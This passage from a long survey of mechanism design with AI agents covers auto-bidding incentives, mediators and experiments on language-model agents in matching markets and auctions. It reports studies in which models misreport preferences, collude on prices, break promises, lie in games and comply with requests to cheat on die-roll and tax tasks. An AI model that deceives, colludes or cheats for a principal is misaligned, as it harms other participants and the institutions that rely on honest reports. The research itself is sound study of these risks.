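When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces 15 units instead of 10. Firm 1 would earn less from this if firm 2's agent still produced 10 units, but that agent cuts its output to 7.5, so firm 1 earns more. Firm 2 has the same incentive to understate its cost. The firms end up in the last row, where neither can gain by changing its declaration and both earn less than if they had both been honest.

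Kolumbus and Nisan call a setting "manipulation-free" if no owner can gain by misinforming its agent when all the others are honest. They show that many simple games are not manipulation-free, including some in which one player has a dominant strategy.

### How the agents learn

Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024) found in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* that the second-price result depends on which agent learns faster. If the losing agent learns faster than the winning one, its bids settle at its declared value. Firm 1 would then pay about 50 cents and regret its lie. If the winning agent learns at least as fast, the losing agent's bids stay below its declared value.

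Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues showed in 2021 that bids also become truthful if each firm's value changes at random from one auction to the next. The firm with the lower value then varies, so both agents win often enough to learn. Advertising probably lies between the two models. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that an advertiser's value may stay the same for a day or a week, which spans a very large number of auctions.

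Q-learning gives the opposite result. In experiments by Banchio and Skrzypacz, agents using this learning method bid truthfully in second-price auctions and colluded in first-price ones. An auctioneer would therefore need to know what software the bidders use to tell which auction rule encourages honesty.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest adding a little randomness to the auction, so that a lower bidder sometimes wins. That bidder's agent then gets some feedback and learns to bid its declared value. The auctioneer loses money whenever it sells to the lower bidder, so the cheapest plan is to use the random rule for a while and then switch to an ordinary second-price auction. The auctioneer has to fix the date of the switch in advance, or the bidders could influence it.

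A better agent could also remove an organization's temptation to lie to it. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) describes a bidding program whose owner can gain very little by lying to it, however the rivals bid. The owner's maximum total gain from lying grows with the square root of the number of auctions, so the average gain per auction shrinks toward zero.

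Neither approach is designed for agents that can pay each other. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024), the agent that values the item most in a second-price auction can use payments to teach the others to bid zero, which may leave the seller with no revenue.

### Understating a budget

Advertisers often give their autobidder a limit instead of a value. The limit may be a budget or a target cost per acquisition, which caps average ad spending per sale. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, assume that an advertiser wants as much value as possible within its limit and doesn't care about money left over. They call an auction "auto-bidding incentive compatible" if an advertiser can never do better by reporting a false limit, whichever equilibrium the agents reach. Neither first-price nor second-price auctions meet this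 definition.

Their second-price example has two advertisers and four search queries:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to advertiser 1 | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Value to advertiser 2 | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

The budgets are $20 and $49. Each agent makes its budget last by bidding the same percentage of its value on every query, which is called pacing. If both advertisers are honest, the agents can settle on 70 percent for advertiser 1 and 91 percent for advertiser 2. Advertiser 1 then wins queries 1 and 2, worth 42.1, for $19.11. Query 3 would cost it another $22.75.

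Now advertiser 1 reports a budget of only $10. Its agent ends up bidding the full values, and advertiser 2's agent bids about 22 percent. Advertiser 1 wins queries 1, 2 and 3, worth 72.1, for $10. Advertiser 2 gets query 4 for $20 and can't add query 3, because that would cost $30 more and put it $1 over budget.

The lie works because it makes the old division of the queries unstable. With $10, advertiser 1 could afford queries 1 and 2 only if advertiser 2 bid less than half of its values. Advertiser 1 would then have to bid an even lower percentage of its own values to leave query 3 to advertiser 2, and at those prices advertiser 2 could afford query 2 as well.

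An honest report can also lead to the better result. If advertiser 1 reports $20 and bids its full values while advertiser 2 bids 30 percent of its values, advertiser 1 wins the same three queries for $13.80, and neither agent can afford another query. When advertiser 1 reports honestly, chance determines which equilibrium the agents reach.

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that the 2023 test is too strict because it compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. They propose two fairer tests, which compare either the worst results of each, as a cautious advertiser would, or the best results, as an optimistic one would. Second-price auctions pass both tests when advertisers report a target cost per acquisition. The proof covers any number of advertisers if agents can set each bid separately,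 but only two advertisers if agents use pacing.

This correction is reasonable but has limits. In the proof for separate bids, the winners can make arbitrarily high bids to keep rivals away, and it's unclear why a real agent would settle on such bids. The results also don't cover budgets. In the example above, a cautious advertiser would still report $10, since that guarantees 72.1 while an honest report might bring only 42.1, though an optimistic advertiser would gain nothing by doing so.

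Alimohammadi and colleagues also find that honesty is best for two advertisers when, roughly, they value the queries similarly and so compete hard for all of them. First-price auctions pass the original test if every agent has to use pacing. But pacing is not the best way to bid in a first-price auction, and an advertiser might get around the requirement by splitting its campaign into several with different limits.

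### Budgets as a way to shade

*Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) instead assumes that advertisers care about the money they keep. Each advertiser gives its autobidder a budget and a maximum bid, and the autobidders use pacing to compete in first-price auctions.

Suppose all the ad space on a website is worth $10 to one advertiser and $6 to another, and neither is short of money. If the first advertiser enters a maximum bid of $10 and no budget, its autobidder bids the full $10, because it is designed to win as much as the limits allow. The advertiser wins all the space but gains nothing, because it pays what the space is worth to it. If it declares a budget of $6 instead, the price falls to $6, and it still wins all the space but gains $4.

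This false budget does little harm, since the space still goes to the advertiser that values it most, at the price a second-price auction would have set. Whether it is a lie is debatable, because the platform gives the advertiser no other way to say that it could spend more but would rather not.

Other cases turn out worse, but Feng and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse. They measure outcomes by liquid welfare, the total amount advertisers would be willing and able to pay for what they get. When no advertiser can gain by changing its instructions, liquid welfare is at least half of the maximum. If advertisers choose their instructions at random or don't know each other's values, liquid welfare is only guaranteed to average at least a quarter of the maximum.

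Budgets are essential to this result. If advertisers can enter only a maximum bid, the best possible allocation may be worth more than the actual one by a factor that grows with the number of advertisers. A budget lets an advertiser bid for more without risking an unexpectedly large bill.

The two papers reach different conclusions partly because they assume different goals. In the auction that Feng and colleagues study, reporting budgets honestly is an equilibrium if advertisers care only about the value they win. An advertiser that wants to keep its money may have a reason to understate its budget. Most firms presumably care about both winning value and keeping money.

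These models also assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, which may not hold. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) notes that second-price auctions with pacing can have several equilibria, and *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) reports that there may be none when bidders choose their pacing percentages strategically. It would then be hard for an advertiser to work out which false report would benefit it, or for an auctioneer to promise that none would.

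### Mediating the choice of agent

Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agent as a game played before the agents meet, and propose a mediator to influence it. In one of their examples, two firms negotiate a contract through agents. Each firm can pick a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and firm 2 can add a tool that looks up market prices.

| | Firm 1's payoff | Firm 2's payoff | Total |
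|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice: both pick cheap models, firm 2 adds the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both use strong models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Mediator bans the tool: both pick cheap models | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both firms prefer the second row to the first, but each gains by switching to a cheap model, whatever the other does. Banning the tool raises the total, though firm 2 is slightly worse off than under free choice.

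A mediator can also promise payments. Suppose two firms must choose between free-form language and a structured format for their agents' messages, and both lose if they choose differently. The mediator can promise a large enough bonus to any firm that picks free-form language while the other doesn't. Both then pick it, so the mediator never has to pay. It could instead flip a coin to choose a format and recommend it to both, which would be fairer if the firms prefer different formats. Or it could influence their choices by choosing what to tell them about the market or its users.

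The first version of the proposal, *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025), relied on invented examples. The 2026 revision adds a case built from recorded bargaining between language models. In this case, two parties each choose one of 13 models. When they can choose freely, they settle on two versions of Claude. Limiting both to a list of Gemini models raises their combined payoff by about 11 percent. Recommending a pair of models, with vouchers paid only if both parties comply, raises it by about 30 percent.

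However, the 11 percent gain requires leaving one older Gemini model off the list. If that model stays on, both parties may choose it and do worse than they would with no mediator. The 13 models are also well behind those now in use, so a mediator would have to keep collecting new data.

Under this scheme, principals would have to give up some freedom over their agents, or at least let the mediator see which ones they use. The vouchers depend on both parties' choices, so the mediator must be able to check those choices, which is easy if it hosts the models and much harder if each organization runs its own. Some principals would also have to accept a loss, as firm 2 does when the mediator bans its tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator could rule out such losses, though it would then have fewer ways to raise the total. They also accept that intervention can do more harm than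 good in some markets and could discourage innovation.

The mediator also needs to know each principal's payoff from each outcome. In the bargaining case, these payoffs were known from recorded games. A hospital or firm would have to reveal its payoffs, or the mediator would have to estimate them. A principal could misreport its payoffs to get a more favorable list or a larger voucher. Madmon and Tennenholtz leave designing mediators that can handle such uncertainty to future research. Approving a model also does little to control what its owner tells it. A hospital could still instruct an approved model to leave out the easy-to-match pairs.

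## Experiments on truthful reporting by language-model agents

The learning agents in models of delegated bidding follow fixed rules, so researchers can use a theorem to predict their bids. A language model instead reads a description of the clearinghouse's rule and decides what to submit, so researchers have to run it to find out whether it reports truthfully.

A language model can misreport by mistake, for example by bidding below its value in an auction where a low bid can only hurt the bidder. It can also misreport because the allocation rule rewards misreporting, as a rule that maximizes transplants rewards a hospital for hiding its easily matched patient-donor pairs. Better models and clearer instructions should make mistakes rarer, but better models could also make profitable misreports more common, because finding them takes some skill.

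### Five matching rules

Hoshino and colleagues set up small markets with five applicants and five places, such as jobs or school seats. Each applicant had a language-model agent, which saw everyone's true rankings and a description of the allocation rule, then submitted a ranking. The researchers gave the agents full information because that makes it easiest to find lies that would benefit an applicant.

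They tested five rules:

- Deferred acceptance lets a school drop an applicant later if a better one applies.
- Random serial dictatorship puts the applicants in random order, and each takes its favorite remaining place.
- Under top trading cycles, each applicant points to its favorite school and each school points to its favorite applicant. Applicants in a closed loop get the schools they point to, and the others point again.
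- The Boston rule works like deferred acceptance, except that every acceptance is final at once.
- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance looks for applicants who displaced someone at a school that later rejected them anyway. It cancels those applications and runs the match again.

The agents were GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now well behind the best models. Each combination of model, rule, preferences and market story was run 100 times. A report counted as truthful only if it matched the agent's true ranking exactly.

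| Rule | Strategyproof for applicants | Truthful agents | Truthful people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Boston | No | far fewer than under the other rules | many misreported |

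The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance allow the best comparison with people, because they come from the same preferences and nearly the same instructions as an experiment by Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten. (Across all the preferences tested, most rates under ordinary deferred acceptance were close to 100 percent.) The human figures for the other rules are only a rough guide, because they come from experiments with different instructions.

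People were more truthful under the efficiency-adjusted rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, even though only the efficiency-adjusted rule lets them gain by misreporting. The agents were more truthful under ordinary deferred acceptance, which fits the theory better. However, they sometimes named the rule or mentioned dominant strategies when the prompt had done neither, so they may have been recalling textbooks instead of working out the incentives. If so, they might do worse under a rule that few people have written about.

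Top trading cycles shows that a strategyproof rule doesn't guarantee honest reports. Gemini's agents often submitted false rankings even though they couldn't gain by it. As a result, in some job-market settings, fewer than half of the trials ended with an assignment that the applicants couldn't improve by trading places. Honest rankings would always have produced such an assignment. GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the same market was described as being about jobs than when it was described as being about schools or nurseries.

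### Lying where it pays

A small example shows why the Boston rule rewards lying. Schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Ann prefers X, then Y, then Z. Ben's first choice is X, which ranks him above Ann. Cara's first choice is Y, which ranks her below Ann.

If everyone is honest, X takes Ben and Y takes Cara. Ann then applies to Y, which is already full, and ends up at Z. If she instead lists Y first, Y takes her over Cara and she gets her second choice. Under deferred acceptance she wouldn't need to lie, because Y would drop Cara when Ann applied.

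Hoshino and colleagues found that agents who misreported under the Boston rule often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. In some positions in the market, they nearly always did at least as well. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreports seldom helped the agents and often hurt them, even in markets where a well-chosen lie would have helped.

This comparison doesn't quite prove that each lie helped the agent that told it. Several agents were lying at once, so an agent could have gained from another agent's inaccurate ranking. Measuring the gain from a single lie would require rerunning the match with only that agent's ranking corrected. Still, the same models lied far more under a rule that rewards lying, which is hard to explain by mistakes alone.

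### Bidding too low by mistake

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) studied mistakes directly by using rules under which an agent never gains by lying. Three agents bid for an item in sealed-bid, second-price auctions, where an agent's best bid is always the item's true value to it. Each agent's value was a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 49.

They compared this sealed-bid auction with an ascending clock. The clock shows a rising price, and at each step every agent decides whether to stay or leave, without knowing who else has left. The last one to stay wins and pays the price at which the runner-up left. If everyone plays honestly, the winner and price are the same as in the sealed-bid auction.

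| Model | Average sealed bid, compared with true value | Average exit price on the clock, compared with true value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 below | $0.10 below |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 below | $1.20 below |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 below | $0.50 below |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 below | $0.30 below |

These averages understate the bidding errors, because bids above and below the true value cancel out. Claude's sealed bids averaged only 50 cents below the true value, but they missed it by about $2 on average.

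The agents' written plans suggest why they bid too low. Most often, they planned to bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one. GPT-4o planned to bid below value in 66 percent of first-price auctions and 68 percent of second-price auctions, so it was not adapting to the auction rule. People, by contrast, tend to bid too high in second-price auctions.

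### Rules that make honesty obvious

The clock is easier because it is obviously strategy-proof, a term the economist Shengwu Li introduced in 2017. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a participant could depart from honest play, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder. When the clock shows $20, leaving gives a gain of zero, and staying with a plan to leave at $30 can't give less. If the price passes $30, staying can only lead to a loss or no gain, so leaving is at least as good. In both cases, the bidder can decide without thinking about what the others will do.

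The comparison is harder with a sealed bid. The worst result of an honest $30 bid is to lose and gain nothing, while the best result of a $25 bid is to win at a price near zero and gain almost $30. The honest bid would also have won at that price, but the bidder has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

Deferred acceptance has an obviously strategy-proof version only when the schools' rankings of applicants meet certain conditions. Zhu and colleagues tested one that asks students yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular school is their favorite among those left. Claude erred in 16 of 194 decisions and Gemma in 3 of 210, while the other two models made no errors. Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with errors in complete rankings, which they measured differently.

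### A short note about why honesty is safe

Adding a short note to a clearinghouse's instructions can reduce misreporting, and it costs less than redesigning the clearinghouse. In ordinary deferred acceptance with four students and four schools, the four models put an average of 4.2 percent of school pairs in the wrong order. A two-sentence note cut this to 0.2 percent. It explained that a rejection only moves a student on to the next choice, and that a ranking determines the order in which schools consider the student, not whether they do.

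Agents in the sealed-bid auction were given a similar note, which explained that their bid decides whether they win but not what they pay. With the note, the average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95. This is weaker evidence than the matching result because Zhu and colleagues tried twenty prompts in the auction. After they corrected for that, the improvement just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

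Other prompts increased the agents' errors. Asking them to predict how others would behave raised the average bidding error from $3.16 to $3.93. A prompt to think one rejection ahead raised ranking errors from 4.2 to 7.8 percent. Telling agents to be risk-averse raised the bidding error to $4.71 and ranking errors to nearly 19 percent. An organization that tells its agent to be cautious or to watch competitors could therefore unintentionally cause it to submit false reports.

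The agents' plans were a poor guide to whether a prompt had improved their bids. The auction note improved bids, but none of the 600 plans written with it repeated its reasoning. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2 to 43 percent but hardly changed the bids. When a plan named a dollar amount, the actual bid was almost always close to it. Someone checking an agent could therefore learn its likely bid from such a plan, but would still have to compare the bid with the item's value.

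### What stronger models get wrong

Zhu and colleagues chose four old models for the main experiments because these models still made enough errors to study. An appendix covers GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard instructions, their sealed bids differed from the true value by only 3 cents on average, which left almost no room for improvement from the helpful notes.

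But rewording the payment rule without changing it caused large errors in some models. The new instructions said that the winner pays a "price to win", set by the highest bid from anyone else, and left out the words "second-highest". Claude Sonnet 5 went from exactly truthful bids to an average error of $8.70, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT models were unaffected.

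Sonnet often calculated its bid correctly from the textbook formula for a first-price auction, but used the formula in the wrong auction. Under that formula, each of three bidders offers two-thirds of the item's value, or $20 for an item worth $30. This error supports the suspicion that models rely partly on recognizing a familiar rule. A clearinghouse should therefore test its exact instructions on the models that participants use.

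Truthfulness also varied by model in a sealed-bid Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, another strategyproof rule, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026). If many organizations use the same model, a mistake it makes could matter a lot, because their errors would all be in the same direction and wouldn't cancel out.

### Will better models lie more when it pays?

Hoshino and colleagues argue that clearinghouses for language-model agents may need stricter guarantees of strategyproofness than those for people. Their Boston result supports this, but they tested only two models and didn't compare weaker and stronger versions of the same one. The old models' failed lies under the efficiency-adjusted rule are ambiguous evidence, because a better model might find the lies that work, or might see that most lies don't and report honestly.

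Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six frontier models in 13,590 scenarios, varying the instructions, the incentives and the difficulty of the task. Instructions and incentives mattered most when models could gain by misstating what they would do later, while difficulty mattered most when they could gain by misstating a fact. A hospital submitting its list of pairs is reporting a fact, so the effect of incentives on promises may not carry over to it.

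The models that manipulated most in one setting were not the ones that manipulated most in another, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. A clearinghouse therefore couldn't rely on a general honesty test to choose which agents to admit.

### Nobody seems to have tested withholding

No published experiment seems to have given a language-model agent a list of its organization's assets, let it leave some out of a report to a clearinghouse, and measured what the organization gained. The Boston result is the closest evidence from a clearinghouse, but choosing the order of schools on a form is accepted behavior, and a model may treat it differently from leaving a patient off a medical list.

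In a related experiment, *MANGO Arena* (2026), language models ran companies in a supply chain and could post messages on a shared board. Depending on the model, between 170 and 207 of 288 messages appeared to share the company's orders, stock or forecasts. An automatic check flagged some messages as hoarding, but these turned out to be false alarms. In one, a supplier was explaining that it had slowed production.

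The companies' orders were less reliable than their messages. Retailers ordered in bursts, such as 24 units twice and then none, although the rules didn't make large orders cheaper. The orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as customer demand. These orders would have badly misled a supplier that treated them as reports of need, even though no retailer was trying to deceive it.

In *Colosseum* (2026), agents run hospital departments and move supplies between stockpiles. The paper studies collusion among agents in a system designed for cooperation. It does not study competing hospitals that hide what they own.

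Researchers could easily build a direct test from the example of two hospitals with four pairs. An agent for hospital A could report both of its pairs or hide them and do the swap within the hospital. Researchers could then change the rule so that hiding pairs no longer benefits the hospital. If the agent hid pairs only when doing so benefited the hospital, that would be good evidence of strategic withholding. If it hid them under both rules, the cause would more likely be a mistake or a habit.

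### Collusion among language-model bidders

There is more evidence that language models can learn to keep prices high together. In an experiment by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which reuses the design, the agents had instructions to maximize long-run profit, and each could see the recent history. Such agents can reach collusive outcomes without instructions to collude, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

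*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put language models on both sides of a market that matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could send each other messages. Oversight by a regulator reduced collusion, while pressure to make more profit made it start sooner and become stronger. Mixing different models among the sellers didn't always reduce collusion, so competing organizations can't rely on using different suppliers to prevent it.

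Prices can also rise without clear collusion. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026), households trade electricity with each other and can otherwise buy it from a utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The sellers' agents kept raising their prices because buyers kept accepting them, and the buyers' agents bid high to avoid paying the utility's price. The amount of electricity traded stayed the same, but sellers kept a growing share of the gains.

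Some experiments give the agents a lot of help. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) had agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent pays its bid and gets a proportional share. Suppose the whole capacity is worth 2 to each of two agents. If both act selfishly, each bids 0.5, gets half the capacity (worth 1) and gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9, while the network's income falls from 1 to 0.2.

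The agents learned to cut their bids together, but they had been told in the prompt that lower bids would benefit everyone, and instructed to signal their intentions, match low bids and punish high ones. The experiment therefore shows that the models could carry out a collusive plan, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. When instructed to maximize only the current round's profit, they settled on the selfish bids.

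With more than two agents, cooperation worked when each agent could see the others' individual choices but not when it could see only the total, even though the total is all an agent needs to calculate its best response. This result gives some support to hiding individual bids, as the FCC has done in spectrum auctions.

But hiding bids may not be enough. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) studied a system much closer to a clearinghouse, in which four power generators declare their costs and an operator calculates the cheapest way to meet demand. The agents used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, rather than language models. Each saw its own output, its own profit and the public prices, but never its rivals' declarations.

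In some cases, the agents still learned to keep prices above the competitive level. High prices alone don't prove collusion, so the researchers also checked whether rivals punished a generator that began to compete, whether that generator could gain at first but earn less once the others responded, and whether prices fell when agents had short memories and cared little about the future. Only some of the high-price outcomes clearly showed signs of collusion.

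## Experiments on deception on behalf of a principal

A hospital can tell its agent to leave certain pairs off the list, or it can ask for as many transplants as possible and let the agent work out how. The second request doesn't mention hiding anything, so people may find it easier to make. Researchers have tested whether people use such indirect requests to get an agent to cheat, and whether language models comply when asked to cheat.

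### Asking for profit instead of a lie

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which totalled 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

In the first experiment, 597 participants either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Some of those who used the program had to write a rule for every number, such as "if the die shows 3, report 6". Others picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to imitate: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six. The rest set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

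| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Through explicit rules | about 75% |
| Through examples | about 50% |
| Through a goal on the dial | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as those in the table.

The dial result overstates dishonesty, because Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of "maximize accuracy" as at least partial cheating. Someone who stopped one notch away may not have thought of it as lying. But the pattern also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of the dial settings.

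A firm that gives its autobidder a goal and a budget is already using something like the dial. But the program in the experiment could earn more only by inflating the rolls, while a hospital's agent could also do better by finding exchanges the staff had missed, so asking a real agent for a good result is not in itself a request to cheat.

### Who refuses to cheat

In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, one set for a human agent and one for a language model. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they didn't ask for more cheating from the model than from the human. Another 975 people then acted as the human agents. They earned up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing cost them money.

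The researchers repeated this with a tax task, using 695 principals and 869 human agents. The principals earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, and a 35 percent tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross. Someone who earned $1 would keep 65 cents by declaring all of it and the whole dollar by declaring nothing. This is closer to withholding patient-donor pairs, because people cheat by leaving something out and somebody else loses. Here the principals did ask for slightly more cheating from models than from human agents. On average, they wanted a model to declare 83 percent of their income and a human agent to declare 85 percent.

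When a principal asked for full cheating, human agents complied about 25 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the task. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied about 95 percent of the time in the die-roll task and 60 percent in the tax task. All four are well behind today's best models.

So an organization that replaces its staff with agents may lose an unplanned safeguard, since some employees won't cheat when told to. The experiment can't show how strong this safeguard is in a hospital. Employees risk their jobs by refusing, while the participants, who were recruited online, risked a few cents. But a transplant coordinator also has professional duties that the participants didn't have.

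Köbis and colleagues also added warnings to the models' instructions. One was a general reminder that dishonesty is unfair, another was a statement that inaccurate reporting of the task is dishonest, and the third was a ban: "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which the model's operator writes, or at the end of the principal's message.

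In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat under all six versions. The three newer models mostly kept cheating under five of them and stopped only under the sixth, a ban at the end of the principal's message. That ban also worked best in the tax task, although some milder warnings worked there too.

A principal who wants to cheat has no reason to add a ban to its own message. A clearinghouse might put the ban in its reporting form, but the experiments did not include a warning from the report's recipient.

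Principals can also get the behavior they want by choosing an agent that already behaves that way. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed people how various agents had reported past die rolls. People preferred the dishonest agents, and they were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If hospitals chose their agents by the number of transplants each had won, they could select for misreporting without anyone intending it.

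*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game where the whole group stands to lose if its members contribute too little. A principal in that game has a selfish reason to want a generous agent, but a hospital with easy-to-match pairs does not.

### Broken promises and false declarations

Three experiments compared what agents said they would do with what they did. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used six single-round games. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same games over ten rounds, with five agents in each group. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) put 20 agents in a contest over resources.

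| | *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* | *When Agents Lie* | Bhandary and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-5-mini |
| Who chose the statement | The researchers | The agent | The agent |
| Share of statements broken | 56.6% on average | 0 to 98.6%, depending on model and game | 44%, or 65% with permission to lie |
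| What the prompt said about lying | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, or that lying was allowed |

In the first two experiments, the prompts told each agent to maximize its own payout. None of the agents in the three experiments had a principal, so the results show how models treat their own statements but don't show how they behave on someone's behalf.

The figure of 56.6 percent should be compared with the 67 percent of promises a model would break if it ignored them. The researchers told each model what it had supposedly promised, and they assigned every possible promise equally often. A model that ignored its promise would therefore keep it by chance half the time in the three games with two options and a sixth of the time in the three games with six. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7 percent, and only Gemini 3 Flash broke more, at 68.2 percent. The smallest of the nine models, a Qwen model, broke 29.4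 percent.

Most of the models therefore seem to have given little or no weight to a promise they had never chosen to make, which is different from setting out to deceive. Supporting this, another model graded the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found that most models, in the majority of their cases, showed little sign of recognizing that they were breaking a promise. Someone who looked for lies in the agents' explanations would have missed many of the broken promises.

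*When Agents Lie* is better evidence of deliberate deception, since the agents made their own promises. Before each round, an agent privately wrote down what it would do and what it would tell the others. Where agents broke their promises most often, these plans already included more than 90 percent of the breaches. But the prompt may have encouraged this by asking separately for the planned action and the public announcement, and by later asking for the agent's "ACTUAL action", which it described as private.

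One of the games shows how little a rate of broken promises can reveal. Five diners split a bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. These are one diner's payoffs:

| What the other four order | Payoff from ordering expensive | Payoff from ordering cheap |
|---|---|---|
| All cheap | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| All expensive | 2.0 | −1.8 |

An agent always earns more by ordering the expensive dish, but all five agents do better if they all order the cheap one. In groups made up of one model, GPT-5.2 agents ordered something other than what they had announced 96.7 percent of the time. They promised to order the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2.0 each. Llama agents had an even higher rate, 98.4 percent, but they announced expensive orders, chose cheap ones and earned about 3.0 each.

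Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round, before anyone had seen results, but only 6 percent in the second. Over all ten rounds, it broke about 27 percent on average. After the first round, its agents kept ordering expensive dishes but mostly announced that they would. This made their announcements reliable but left the group no better off. An honest report to a clearinghouse is more valuable, because the clearinghouse can use it to find a better allocation.

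Some agents did poorly in groups that mixed models. When a single Llama agent announced first in a group with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The Llama agent seems to have believed their promises. This matters for organizations that deal with each other through different suppliers' models, though the gap was much smaller in several of the other games.

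In the resource game, agents built factories and weapons, attacked their neighbors and used up a shared environment. Each turn, an agent could announce whether it would attack next turn, and whom. Bhandary and colleagues counted every mismatch between announcement and action as a lie. Some of these mismatches may have been honest changes of plan, because a neighbor could rearm or lose its factories in the meantime.

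The rise from 44 to 65 percent is more informative than either figure alone because the two conditions differed only in whether the prompt allowed lying. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2 percent of declarations. That share also depends on how often they promised peace, so it doesn't show that they were reluctant to betray anyone.

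When agents could see a record of their neighbors' past honesty, the overall rate of false declarations stayed about the same, but agents attacked less often after promising peace. So if a clearinghouse publishes participants' records of honesty, that alone may not make their agents truthful.

### Training an agent to keep secrets

An agent can also disclose too much. In a rental negotiation described in *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 told the other side its user's budget and lease constraints. *Loyal Agents* defines a loyal agent as one that doesn't leak information a rival could exploit or let a rival's manipulation change its decisions. The researchers built 10,298 scenarios to test and train for this.

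The training against leaks works as follows:

1. The agent writes a reply that should advance its principal's task.
2. A second model plays the opponent. It sees the conversation but not the principal's private information, and it tries to infer that information from the reply.
3. A judge model scores the agent's progress on the task, U, and the leak, L, both between 0 and 1. More damaging secrets count for more.
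4. The agent receives the reward U − 0.5L, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose a tenant has three secrets: the highest rent they can pay (weight 3), a deadline for moving (weight 2) and a liking for the area (weight 1). If a reply reveals only the deadline, L is 2/6, or 0.33. With a task score of 0.67, the reward is about 0.50, compared with 0.67 for an equally useful reply that reveals nothing. An agent that refuses to talk gets no reward because it makes no progress on the task.

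The researchers trained three small models this way. The models' average leakage fell from 37–58 percent to 6–19 percent, and they also made more progress on their tasks. Without this training, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11 percent and GPT-5.5 leaked 19 percent.

The trained models achieved this by learning to leave things out, not by lying more. In samples of 500 replies from each model, at most 3.1 percent contained false or misleading statements, and the rates were similar before and after training. This result is reassuring for negotiations but much less so for reports to a clearinghouse, where omission is the main way to misreport.

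### Loyalty or candor

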